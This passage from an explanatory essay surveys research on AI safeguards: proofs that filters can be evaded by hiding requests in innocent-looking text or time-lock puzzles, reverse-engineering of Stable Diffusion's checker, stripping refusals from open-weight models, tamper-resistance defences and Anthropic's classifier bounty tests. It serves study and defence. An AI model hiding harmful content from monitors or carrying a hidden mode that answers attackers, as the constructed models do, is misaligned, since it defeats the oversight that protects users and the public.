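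A filter could still block any prompt that contained a long, random-looking number, so in the proof the attacker hides the puzzle in ordinary language. A language model writes by making a series of random choices among likely words, as if tossing coins. The attacker has a text generator write an innocent prompt, such as a question about gardening, but replaces the coin tosses with the puzzle and an encrypted request. The model receiving the prompt recovers the tosses from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter could also recover the tosses, but it could not distinguish them from real coin tosses.

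A single word does not always reveal the coin tosses that produced it. If the generator should choose a certain word three times in four, it can toss two coins and choose that word on three of the four outcomes, but someone who sees the word cannot tell which of the three occurred. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the unused randomness over to the next choice, so that a long enough text reveals the tosses behind it.

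In the formal theorem, "much faster" means that if the puzzle takes t steps, the filter has far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is 1,000,000 and ε is one half, for example, t^ε is 1,000. The proof shows that a suitable ε exists but doesn't give its value, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover a filter with a tenth of the model's time. Engineers therefore can't use the theorem to work out how large a filter they need.

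The theorem also depends on the assumption that people who lack the primes have no shortcut for the squarings. Nobody has proved this, although decades of experience support it. A large quantum computer could find the primes and break this type of puzzle. Cryptographers have built other puzzles on a problem they expect to be hard for quantum computers.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to stronger filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model comes with a public key that the attacker can use, even a filter slower than the model cannot detect the malicious prompts within any practical time. Both versions require a model that cooperates with attackers. Another version uses watermarks, which are hidden marks in a text, and covers filters that rewrite prompts as well as reject them. If a watermark survives a certain kind of editing, someone could build a model that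 responds harmfully whenever it detects the mark, and a filter that makes only that kind of edit would not prevent this.

### Filters on the answer

An output filter has more information because it can read both the prompt and the answer. Theorem 4 (Theorem 2 in the 2026 version) shows that this is sometimes not enough. For any model, there is another that runs about as fast and gives harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

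The result depends on what counts as harm. Ball and colleagues use a "harmfulness oracle", a function that scores every answer, giving harmless ones zero. Neither the model nor the filter can query it, though both may have learned from examples of its scores. The oracle represents what happens when someone acts on the answer. In one of their examples, a complex business plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company drop clients with certain characteristics, and the plan might look sensible until the company carries it out.

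In the proof, the model hides a harmful message in its answer with a time-lock puzzle that would take the model or the filter far too long to solve. The model can still create the puzzle because puzzles of this kind are easy to make. The oracle can solve it because the oracle is a mathematical function, not a program with limited time.

This concedes a lot to the attacker. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem has little bearing on an answer that gives a weapon recipe in plain words. If the recipe were inside a puzzle, the user would have to solve the puzzle before using it. A shorter puzzle would make this practical, since a patient user might leave a computer running overnight, while the filter has to decide in a fraction of a second. The 2026 version therefore limits its conclusion to filters with less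 computing power than is available where people use the answer.

### Constructed models and real ones

These theorems show that some models, which the researchers designed for the proof, defeat external filters. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn against concluding more than that. For every honest model and source of prompts, there is an adversarial pair that can replace them and defeat the filter, but this does not mean that attackers can jailbreak a particular model in use. Quanta Magazine overstates the results when it concludes that there will seemingly always be a way through any walls people build.

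Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography often look contrived until somebody exploits them. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial programs on a blockchain. The attacker stole more than $60 million by using a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. The example shows that such flaws can matter, but not how often they do, because the many theoretical weaknesses that never led to an attack attract little attention.

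Ball and colleagues give a better argument in the 2026 version. A regulator or customer may have to filter a model it cannot inspect. A guarantee that the filter works would have to hold for every possible model, so one counterexample rules it out. For example, a bank that buys access to another company's model and adds its own filter could not count on the filter to reveal a hidden mode that an insider had trained into the model. The argument is less relevant to a provider that trained its own model carefully and wants to stop ordinary jailbreaks.

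In small tests on real models, Ball and colleagues found that two freely available filters missed many known jailbreaks, and usually missed more when the text took extra computation to decode. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applied the same general idea to products in use, with some success. These tests confirm that a gap in computing power can be a practical weakness. The prompts they used were not provably indistinguishable from innocent ones, so better filters might catch them.

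Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, examined whether more filtering could reduce harmful output to zero. They argue that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, so there are always some left for a filter to catch. They put several kinds of filter around a range of current models and gradually raised the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter.

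This is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Both the filters and the labels used to classify answers as harmful relied largely on keywords and other simple signs. A keyword-based label can count a refusal as harmful if it repeats the dangerous word, which would keep the measured rate above zero however good the filter was. Better filters might also have achieved a lower rate.

The theorems all concern the worst case and do not predict how often a filter fails. A filter could stop 99 of every 100 real attacks, and so be well worth having, without contradicting any of the theorems.

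### A learning problem or a security problem

An earlier paper, *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), draws on similar mathematics to argue that companies had treated filtering as a machine learning problem when it is a security problem. Rather than collecting more examples of harmful text to train a better classifier, engineers who treat it as a security problem should expect attackers to look for whatever mistakes remain, and should limit the damage that a mistake can do.

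Their case depends on distinguishing filters that judge meaning, such as a rule against instructions for crime, from filters that check form, such as a rule against the words on a list. The first two of their three arguments are about meaning.

The first result uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore cannot always tell whether code that a model reads or writes is malicious, though many programs are easy to judge. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

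Their second argument concerns codes. Suppose the homework tutor from the first section may write "Good luck" but not "x = 7", and the pupil and the tutor can use any code they like. "Good luck", or any other permitted sentence, could then stand for "x = 7", and a filter that reads only the answer cannot rule this out. A filter that has to block disguised solutions as well as plain ones must therefore block everything or allow everything.

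This proof assumes a model that can apply any code correctly, but real models make mistakes, although tools such as a program interpreter help them. The strict result also does not cover a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer, since the prompt may reveal the code. Ball and colleagues point out that their construction needs no secret code between the user and the model, because anyone who runs the computation for long enough can solve the puzzle.

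The third argument applies to both kinds of filter. It concerns users who split a forbidden project into permitted parts, which is the problem that makes account monitoring necessary. Splitting works only if the user knows which parts to request and how they fit together. A pupil who can break a solution into separate lines of arithmetic, for example, may need little help.

A provider could prevent most of this by allowing only requests and answers from an approved list. That might suit a bank's menu of common questions, but it would limit a general model to pre-approved answers. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend two standard methods from computer security: restricting what each user or source of text may access, and monitoring users.

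The security view is more convincing when attackers are skilled and persistent, since a classifier with a low average error rate may still make the mistake they are looking for. But the two views are compatible. A better classifier slows attackers down and makes them use more resources, which gives the people who monitor accounts more time to notice them.

### Safeguards outside the proofs

These results are not a reason to move filters to the user's side. An external filter on a phone checks the same text as one on a server, usually with less computing power, and the user can delete it. A provider can at least run a larger filter on its servers, or send suspicious requests to a slower, more thorough one.

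A provider can also use classifiers that read its model's internal state while the model works. The main theorems do not cover these classifiers, but later experiments test them. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors working for governments should have access to a model's weights, and that spending on safety must at least match spending on capability. The advice on access follows fairly naturally from the proofs, but the advice on spending does not, because a theorem about how long a filter may run on one prompt cannot determine a company's budget. Marinov and Fitzgerald also note that even a filter as powerful as the model might be fooled.

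The proofs also don't cover limits on accounts. A cap on the number of requests works without judging what they mean. A provider can suspend an account because of a stolen payment card or a complaint from a victim, even if every prompt looked innocent. However, monitoring that relies only on a classifier's flags will miss whatever the classifier misses.

The proofs do not apply to limits on tools either. The bank's cap on transfers only compares two numbers, so a request hidden in a puzzle cannot get around it.

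## Tests of safeguards that users can reach

The mathematical results concern filters that an attacker has to deceive. If the filter runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can switch it off instead. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this from its public release in 2022.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. It needed only about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so many people could run it at home. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier "included by default" and told users that they could readily adjust its settings. According to ActuIA, a French news site about AI, users could also disable the classifier. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

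Stable Diffusion's safety checker examined each finished picture before the user saw it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the published code how the checker operated. A separate program converted the picture into a list of numbers representing its content and compared that list with 17 others, each representing a forbidden concept. If the picture was close enough to any of them, the software blacked it out. The checker was stricter with pictures that resembled any of three additional concepts, all depictions of children.

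The developers had published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The checker therefore let through violence and gore, and it missed some sexual images too. It also produced false positives, blocking 8 of 15 attempts to picture Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's or with "a man" or "a woman".

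The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users from explicit content. The secrecy mostly harmed people who relied on the checker. Someone building a children's drawing app on the model, for example, could not easily discover that the checker did not screen for violence. The secrecy did not hinder people who wanted to remove the checker, because they could do so without knowing what it screened for.

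A longer list of concepts would have fixed the gap in coverage, but users could still have turned the checker off. Rando and colleagues suggested removing sensitive pictures from the training data instead, which they expected to work much better than any output filter. They tested a set of examples, so they do not report an overall failure rate, nor do they show how many people turned the checker off.

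*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites investigations showing that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This harm occurred outside the laboratory, but nobody can tell how much of it a hosted service would have prevented.

### What refusals conceal

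A language model's refusals are not stored in a separate file that can be deleted, but removing them may leave the rest of the model intact. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, measured how much dangerous ability a model has once its refusals are removed. They call the difference in dangerous ability between the model with and without refusals its safety gap.

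They measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they asked each model 283 questions about biological weapons and had another program judge whether it complied. For knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model that guessed would get about 25%. They multiplied the two results to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". For example, a model that complied with 90% of the requests and answered 80% of the test questions correctly would score 0.72.

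Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to five of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after their refusals were removed. Scores on the knowledge test rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed them.

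Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while the altered models' scores rose with size. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even before it was altered. Testing only the released versions would have made the largest model seem about as safe as the smallest. The relevant test for an open-weight model is therefore one run on the versions people can make from it.

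The retraining used only 51 examples. It typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage to larger models. A different method, which changes the weights without training, left the quality of those answers almost unchanged, but Dombrowski and colleagues could not apply it to the largest model with the hardware they had.

The score is only a proxy for danger. Nobody in the study tried to make anything, and a model that passes a multiple-choice test may still give useless advice about a laboratory procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score could be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test. The widening gap also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families are too few to show a general pattern.

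### Ten minutes without special hardware

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes tests the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without a research laboratory or specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss.

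The journalists and Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. Google replied that this technical challenge applies to every open model and that it rigorously evaluates the safety of its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently mitigate that risk.

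The test is good evidence about how much skill and effort it takes to remove safety features. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that this once took a more informed and persistent person, and that it is now much easier for the average person. The test is weaker evidence about danger, because the report gives no success rate on a fixed set of questions and does not establish that the altered models' answers would have worked.

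The tool's creator claims that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. The creator has a reason to report high figures, and even if the figures are accurate, downloads don't show how many people use the models. Many people who dislike refusals want a model for fiction or blunt conversation. Casper and colleagues confirm the general pattern, counting thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

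Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to illustrate that developers cannot recall published weights. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a hosted model, excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of their review.

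### Twenty-one models under attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of the same Llama model with defences added by other researchers.

After each attack, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful result, provided that the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had fallen by no more than a tenth.

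That condition makes the result much more informative. Without it, one attack reduced an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to everything, but it has lost most of the competence that would make its help dangerous. Earlier studies that measured only whether a model stopped refusing could mistake it for a dangerous one.

Even with the condition, at least one attack raised each model's score above 0.74, across all 21 models. Retraining on harmless material also weakened the refusals, though less. The undefended Llama model used for comparison averaged 0.35 after harmless retraining and 0.85 after malicious attacks. A company that retrains an open-weight model on its own documents may therefore damage the safeguards unintentionally, and should test the refusals again before customers use the model.

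In a preliminary test, two larger models were no better protected than their smaller versions. Under one kind of attack, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller Qwen model.

These scores describe a worst case, in which the attacker searches for the best method and settings. They also depend on how convincing an answer looks, so a fluent answer with a fatal mistake could score highly. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85% of attempts at real harm would succeed.

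### Training a model to resist changes

These problems would matter less if developers could make refusals that survive retraining, an aim researchers call tamper resistance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method called TAR. During training, the developer simulates someone retraining the model to cause harm, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times with different simulated attacks, while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

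Freezing the model would be an easier defence to build, but it would stop people from adapting the model, which is a main attraction of open weights. The TAR paper therefore describes a test in which a protected model was retrained on economics texts. It concludes that the model could still learn from harmless data while its safeguard against biological and chemical knowledge remained in place. The test covered only one subject and one set of training settings.

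Another defence against tampering is to train the model so that any adjustment towards harmful answers also makes its answers to ordinary questions worse. An attacker who retrains it to stop refusing should end up with a model that no longer works properly.

Both approaches can only make attacks harder. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence succeeds if it makes this too much work for most people who would try. Researchers usually measure that work in training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, note that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other teams attacked those defences, the best held for several hundred steps.

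The difference is understandable, because an inventor tests the attacks that the defence was built to stop, whereas a rival team looks for settings the inventor did not consider. *TamperBench* standardises the second kind of test, and few defences did well in it. TAR lowered the Llama model's worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

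Hossain and colleagues then tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41.

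A defence that survives a weak attack of this kind is still useful for some purposes. It could protect against similar accidents, such as a business retraining a model on old customer messages that include a few abusive ones. It could also help a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service and screens its customers' data. But it would not stop someone who has the model's weights and wants to remove its refusals.

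Few developers appear to use even these partial defences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI companies in late 2025. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had released the weights of at least one model, and the institute listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for any of those releases.

### Changes that need no retraining

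Attackers may also get around a defence against retraining by using other methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines whether such defences stop people who never retrain the model. Somebody who runs a model at home controls every word it receives and can interfere with its internal calculations while it runs. Manipulating the input or the calculations takes far fewer resources than retraining.

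The researchers tested three models that represent different approaches to safety: Qwen3.5-9B, a recent general model; SafeLM-1.7B, which had safety built in during its first and longest stage of training; and a small Llama model with a self-destructing defence. The safeguards designed to withstand harmful retraining were all still brittle under changes that take fewer resources than retraining, and the models gave substantially more harmful answers.

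Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found much the same for TAR and a self-destructing defence. Without an attack, the models usually answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Known methods that require no retraining raised that share to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than the self-destructing defence, but it still usually failed several times as often as it did without an attack. The higher figures count a request as a success if any of up to 96 attempts worked, although ten well-chosen attempts had most of the same effect.

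The explanation in both cases is that the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A self-destructing defence damages the model when an attacker retrains it, but someone who reaches the same knowledge another way does not trigger the defence. Kuo and colleagues added a rehearsal of one of the less demanding attacks to the model's training, which reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. The remaining problem is large, and attackers can still try methods the developers did not rehearse.

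Both studies tested models of at most 9 billion parameters on standard lists of harmful requests. Neither measured whether the models' answers to these requests gave usable help. Given these results, developers should not describe a model as tamper-resistant after testing it only against retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model before release against changes to its prompt, internal activity and weights.

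### Leaving dangerous material out

If a model still has the knowledge it refuses to share, a developer could try to keep it from learning that knowledge in the first place. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

To search hundreds of millions of documents with little computing power, the researchers first used a program to flag those with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 92% of the documents passed without further review. The researchers tried two policies for the rest. Under the strict one, they discarded every flagged document. Under the milder one, they had a small classifier review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put back those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the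 computing power needed to train the model.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the models. The models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, very roughly 2,000 books' worth. Earlier defences added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

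An attacker can remove refusals with 51 examples because the model already has the knowledge. If the knowledge is missing, the attacker has to assemble a specialist library, and someone who can collect and select that material may need the model's help less. Users have this safeguard in their possession, as they did the Stable Diffusion checker, but to defeat it they have to add the missing knowledge.

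A user can also fill the gap in a filtered model's knowledge without retraining the model. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model connected to a search engine might find the same information by itself. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's internal handling of dangerous subjects helped against information supplied in the prompt. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

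Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as writing insults or obeying harmful requests. A model can learn to be rude, for example, from almost any large collection of human writing. Filtering is harder still for computer security, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it require overlapping knowledge.

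There are also doubts about filtering for larger models. OpenAI used it for its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it proved ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and companies often do not publish how much they removed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to compete with the best models of their size.

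Ethayarajh also objected in The Irish Times that a model trained without material on dangerous subjects could be "naive" and fail to detect when someone is using it for harm. This would matter most for a hosted model, whose provider can also rely on the model's refusals and outside checks. Users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so leaving dangerous material out of its training data is probably the better safeguard.

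O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with harmless questions about related biology, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. They did not test whether the filtered model would hinder someone in a laboratory. But their experiment shows that a safeguard can last much longer than refusals do when the user controls the model, if the developer decides what to leave out of the training data before training begins.

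### Models that the user runs but cannot open

Almost everything described above depends on the user being able to read or change the model. Encrypted weights and protected hardware would ideally prevent both. The experiments on open weights help to show what such protection would have to achieve, but they do not measure how secure a particular chip is against its owner.

If the hardware protection worked, it would block retraining, direct edits to the weights and interference with the model's internal calculations. It would not by itself control the text the model receives, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that manipulating this text could be enough to bypass safeguards. The protected part of the device would therefore also need to add the system prompt, check the request and inspect the answer before releasing it. Leaving those steps to an app outside the protected part would repeat,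 within a single phone, the mistake described in MITRE's CWE-602.

The same distinction applies to the models that phone makers build into their operating systems. An app developer who can only send text to such a model can tamper with it much less than one who can retrain it or read its weights. A maker that offers developers some retraining would have to recheck the model's refusals afterwards, since even harmless retraining weakened them in *TamperBench*.

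Breaking the hardware protection would have wider consequences than jailbreaking a model on a server, because one owner who extracted and decrypted the weights could publish them, and the maker's later fixes would not reach the published copy. The protection a model needs therefore depends partly on how much it would help an attacker. In the FAR.AI study, larger models had more knowledge, so a model small enough for a phone is likely to help an attacker less than the largest hosted models would, and its maker can accept weaker protection. A maker putting a much more capable model on customers' machines could combine hardware protection with filtered training data, which would still limit the model's knowledge if someone broke the protection.

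## Tests of safeguards on the provider's servers

Users cannot switch off a hosted model's filters, so tests of server-side safeguards measure how much work it takes to find wording that gets past the filters and how many harmless requests the filters block.

Some of the most detailed test results concern Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic built around its Claude models. Anthropic's researchers designed the tests, and the company paid rewards to the people who attacked the system. Government testers, who have less stake in a good result, have since examined similar safeguards.

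### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the content a classifier should allow and the content it should block. For example, their rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without trained refusals then wrote requests and answers of every kind on the list. The researchers used programs to translate and reword these examples and to put some into the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless questions from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate examples without waiting for real attacks. The rules about allowed content are just as necessary, because a classifier trained only on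 forbidden chemistry might block all chemistry.

The first version had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the request before the model answered. The output classifier estimated, after each token of the answer, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the server stopped the answer. Both classifiers covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not other harms such as fraud or harassment.

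### The first version

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues consider such methods especially dangerous because an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not recognise a wrong answer.

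Of those invited, 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400, so they report "over 3,000 hours". Nobody found a method that got the guarded model to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One person seemed to have succeeded, but this was due to a programming error. The server kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A provider therefore has to test the whole system, including the code that carries out the classifier's decisions.

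The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. It stopped more than 95% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's own chat service by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. Both increases were measured on the less strict version, while the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so no single system had both results.

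A public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

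The challenge was easier than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Even so, participants defeated the safeguard within a week without being able to alter it.

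### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining weaknesses to the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers. The output classifier did not have access to the request, so it could miss an answer in a code that the request had set up, as in the earlier example of the homework tutor. The input classifier checked only the request, which, if scattered through a long, innocent text, might not be recognisable until the model began to answer.

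Hiding a request in this way also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods on a set of very difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but this fell to 32% under one method and 49% under the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

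The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with everything before it, including the request. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to one with separate classifiers. They found one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours, compared with four that had taken an average of 27 hours. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing because a larger model had to read every answer.

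### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so a provider can save money by examining them less thoroughly. Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. Only the larger classifier could refuse a request, so when the small one flagged a harmless exchange, the mistake used extra computing but did not by itself block the user.

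If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, which is roughly their ratio, the average is 1 + (0.1 × 3) = 1.3 units instead of 3. This saving, newer models and more efficient software together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. The small classifier accounted for about three quarters of the remaining compute because it still had to read every exchange.

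The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. While a language model processes a text, it represents each token internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b. Here the a's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The probe then converts z into a probability of harm, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

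In an invented example with only two activations, the weights are 2 and −1, and b = −3. If both activations are 1, z is −2 and the probability of harm is about 12%. If the first activation rises to 3, z is 2 and the probability is about 88%. A real probe does the same calculation with many thousands of activations. This takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated the activations to write its answer. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

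A probe that reacted to every token separately would raise many false alarms, so the researchers trained it on averages over 16 tokens, which left a single odd word with little effect. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating those as harmless. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. This still penalised it heavily for confident alarms in harmless conversations.

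On about 7,000 stored attack conversations, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two did better together than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange, and suspicious ones go to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe's.

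Cunningham and colleagues report these results for the four designs:

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
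| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The widely quoted 40-fold saving in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with separate classifiers, the saving is nearly 30-fold, still enough to change what a provider can practically run on every request.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of live requests, about a third fewer than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. It refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the 0.38% was an increase over the model's normal refusals and came from a small sample. The 0.05% was measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, during which the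 system ran in the background.

Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Opus 5 also use a probe on the model's activations as their first step, according to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products. NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI added classifiers of this type to GPT-5.6, and that they can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it can continue. A probe needs access to the model's internal state, so a deployer who rents a model and adds a filter normally cannot use one.

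### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that succeeded on all eight of the test's questions about weapons. For each question, a language model listed the details that a full answer would contain, and an attack succeeded if the guarded model's answer scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's.

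One attack succeeded on more than five of them after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues classify it as a "high-risk vulnerability", but elsewhere in the paper they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a field, which would include this attack. Someone who needs help with six of eight steps may also be able to find the other two in a library.

Attackers found too few weaknesses for a precise comparison. If the final system had been as weak as the one with separate classifiers, they would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries. They found one, which is encouraging, but luck could account for some of the difference. The researchers also changed the test between versions by replacing four questions, raising the top reward and giving attackers sample questions with marking guides. All of these changes should have made attacks easier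 to develop or more worthwhile.

A reward programme also cannot represent every attacker. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large classifier either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similar experts could probably defeat the final version, though perhaps with more work.

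Other testers use different definitions. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed a draft of a common scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first counts most, since a jailbreak that produces only what people can already get elsewhere does little damage. The draft covers cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

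### How long government experts need

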